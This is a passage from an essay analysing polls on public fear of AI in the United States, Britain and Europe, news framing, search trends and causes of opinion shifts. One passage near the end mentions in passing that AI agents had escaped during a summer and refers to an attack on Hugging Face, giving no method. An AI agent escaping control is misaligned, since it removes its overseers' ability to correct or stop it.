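| Worry | 73% of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Priority | 6% of American voters put AI in their top two issues. | The Argument |
| Support for rules | 86% of Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. | Quinnipiac University Poll |
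| Action | Almost a quarter of Britons say that warnings made them use AI less or stop. | LBC |

The last row comes closer to measuring behaviour than anything else in these polls, but it is still self-reported. Most of the group said they had cut down, not stopped. People are often wrong about why they changed a habit, and someone who was bored with a chatbot might well give a reason that sounds better. The companies' usage records for September would be better evidence.

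Cutting down on chatbots is also a private act. Legislators would care most about how people vote, and in the American midterms candidates talked to voters much more about data centres than about extinction.

### Outside the United States

Politico's September poll also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. According to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* ("They want to slow the development of AI"), a Ukrainian report on the poll, between 55 and 65 per cent of respondents, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Between 45 and 51 per cent wanted to pause the development of more powerful systems, and between 31 and 40 per cent wanted it to continue.

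Across the six countries, an average of 12 per cent thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The American figure was 17 per cent, so the other five countries averaged about 11. Americans are therefore more likely to hold the extreme view, but the more moderate fear is about as common in Europe and Canada as in the United States.

In Britain, 37 per cent of Opinium's respondents wanted to pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards exist, and another 18 per cent wanted to stop developing them altogether. In a King's College London survey, reported in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, 57 per cent of Britons expected widespread unemployment, and only 24 per cent considered AI positive for humanity. University students were more hopeful, with 43 per cent considering it positive, whereas young adults in America are growing more pessimistic.

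AI was a low priority in Europe too, at least in 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues report a survey that June of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But 57 per cent were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships, so they may care about AI's effects without thinking of AI itself as an issue.

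### What the news carries

Most people encounter these narratives through the news, but there is little systematic evidence on how often reporters use each one. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study by Roe and Perkins of British headlines from ChatGPT's first months, and say that alarmist coverage of AI often echoes the theme of existential risk. That study can't show how often American television repeats the argument about China, or how often articles quote company leaders promising cures without also quoting a biologist. Testing Philip Ball's complaint that the industry sets the terms of debate would also require counting whom reporters quote, over several years and in more than one country.

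News coverage of a poll can make a narrative seem stronger than the detailed answers do. In a Politico poll that offered a range of answers, more people chose "moderate risk" than either of the two stronger options. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), accurately combined all three. A headline saying that five in six Americans don't think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity would have been just as accurate.

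Internet searches are a rough measure of how people respond to news. Trippenbach and colleagues found, in Google data up to September 2025, that searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Even then there were few, and the Bletchley summit that November made little difference. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher than that peak in August 2025, after reports about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, though they had not risen after either of the open letters.

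One boy's death apparently led more people to search for information about AI regulation than a warning about human extinction did. However, people also search for subjects that shock them, and may forget them within a week.

### What moves opinion

Most of this evidence can't show what caused public opinion to change, because essays, products and incidents appeared around the same time. Our World in Data also notes that long-run, comparable polling on AI is rare. But the timing of the shifts in opinion makes some explanations more plausible than others.

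The biggest change in Pew's figures is the rise in concern from 38 to 52 per cent between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT became popular and the two open letters appeared in that period, so the product and the warnings could each explain the rise. The overall figure then barely moved for three years, despite Altman's and Amodei's essays, a bestseller about extinction and a statement with tens of thousands of signatures. If such texts had a large and lasting effect on public opinion, it should have shown up by June 2026, unless the optimistic and alarming ones cancelled each other out.

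YouGov got a similar result when it asked about extinction. Concern was slightly lower in November 2023 than in April, although the statement on extinction came out in between. Concern then fell to 36 per cent, and had recovered to 43 per cent by June 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale three months later, so it can't have caused that rise.

Expected job losses are a more likely explanation for recent changes in opinion, particularly among young people. Gallup found that between 2025 and 2026, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent, and the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36 to 47 per cent. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects. The influence could run the other way, since people who already dislike AI may be more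 willing to believe that it will destroy jobs.

People worry about other people's jobs more than their own. In Pew's June survey, 71 per cent expected fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. But Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that only 30 per cent of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21 per cent a year earlier. Much of the fear about work must therefore come from what people hear, including company leaders' predictions of mass unemployment, as well as from what has happened to them.

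Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reported that Americans were using AI more but had come to view it more negatively. Yet in YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51 per cent of those who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, compared with 26 per cent of the public as a whole. Both findings can be true if people who like AI use it most and many others now use it because they have little choice at work or when searching online.

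September 2026 is the closest thing to a test of how a heavily publicised extinction warning affects public opinion. Jacob Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown after a summer in which AI agents had escaped, and 69 per cent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news about the slowdown. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent, but sampling error alone could produce a gap of nearly four points with samples of about this size. Quinnipiac's poll at the end of September found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, nearly the same as in March.

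The warnings may still have changed opinion on narrower questions, such as whether to slow AI down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent said slowing it down would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad, but nobody had asked the same people in August. To measure a change, a pollster would have had to interview the same group before and after Coxon's resignation. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the attack on Hugging Face, because Amodei's essay was largely about the attack.

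Politics also affects who heeds the warnings. Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about extinction in 2023, but by September 2026 they were 17 points apart. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious that month, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. CBS News found in the same week that views on AI did not closely follow party, so the size of the gap depends on the question. Still, one side moved 19 points on extinction and the other did not move at all, which would be hard to explain if the warnings persuaded people by their arguments alone. By September 2026, a Republican president was telling his supporters that the dangers were exaggerated.
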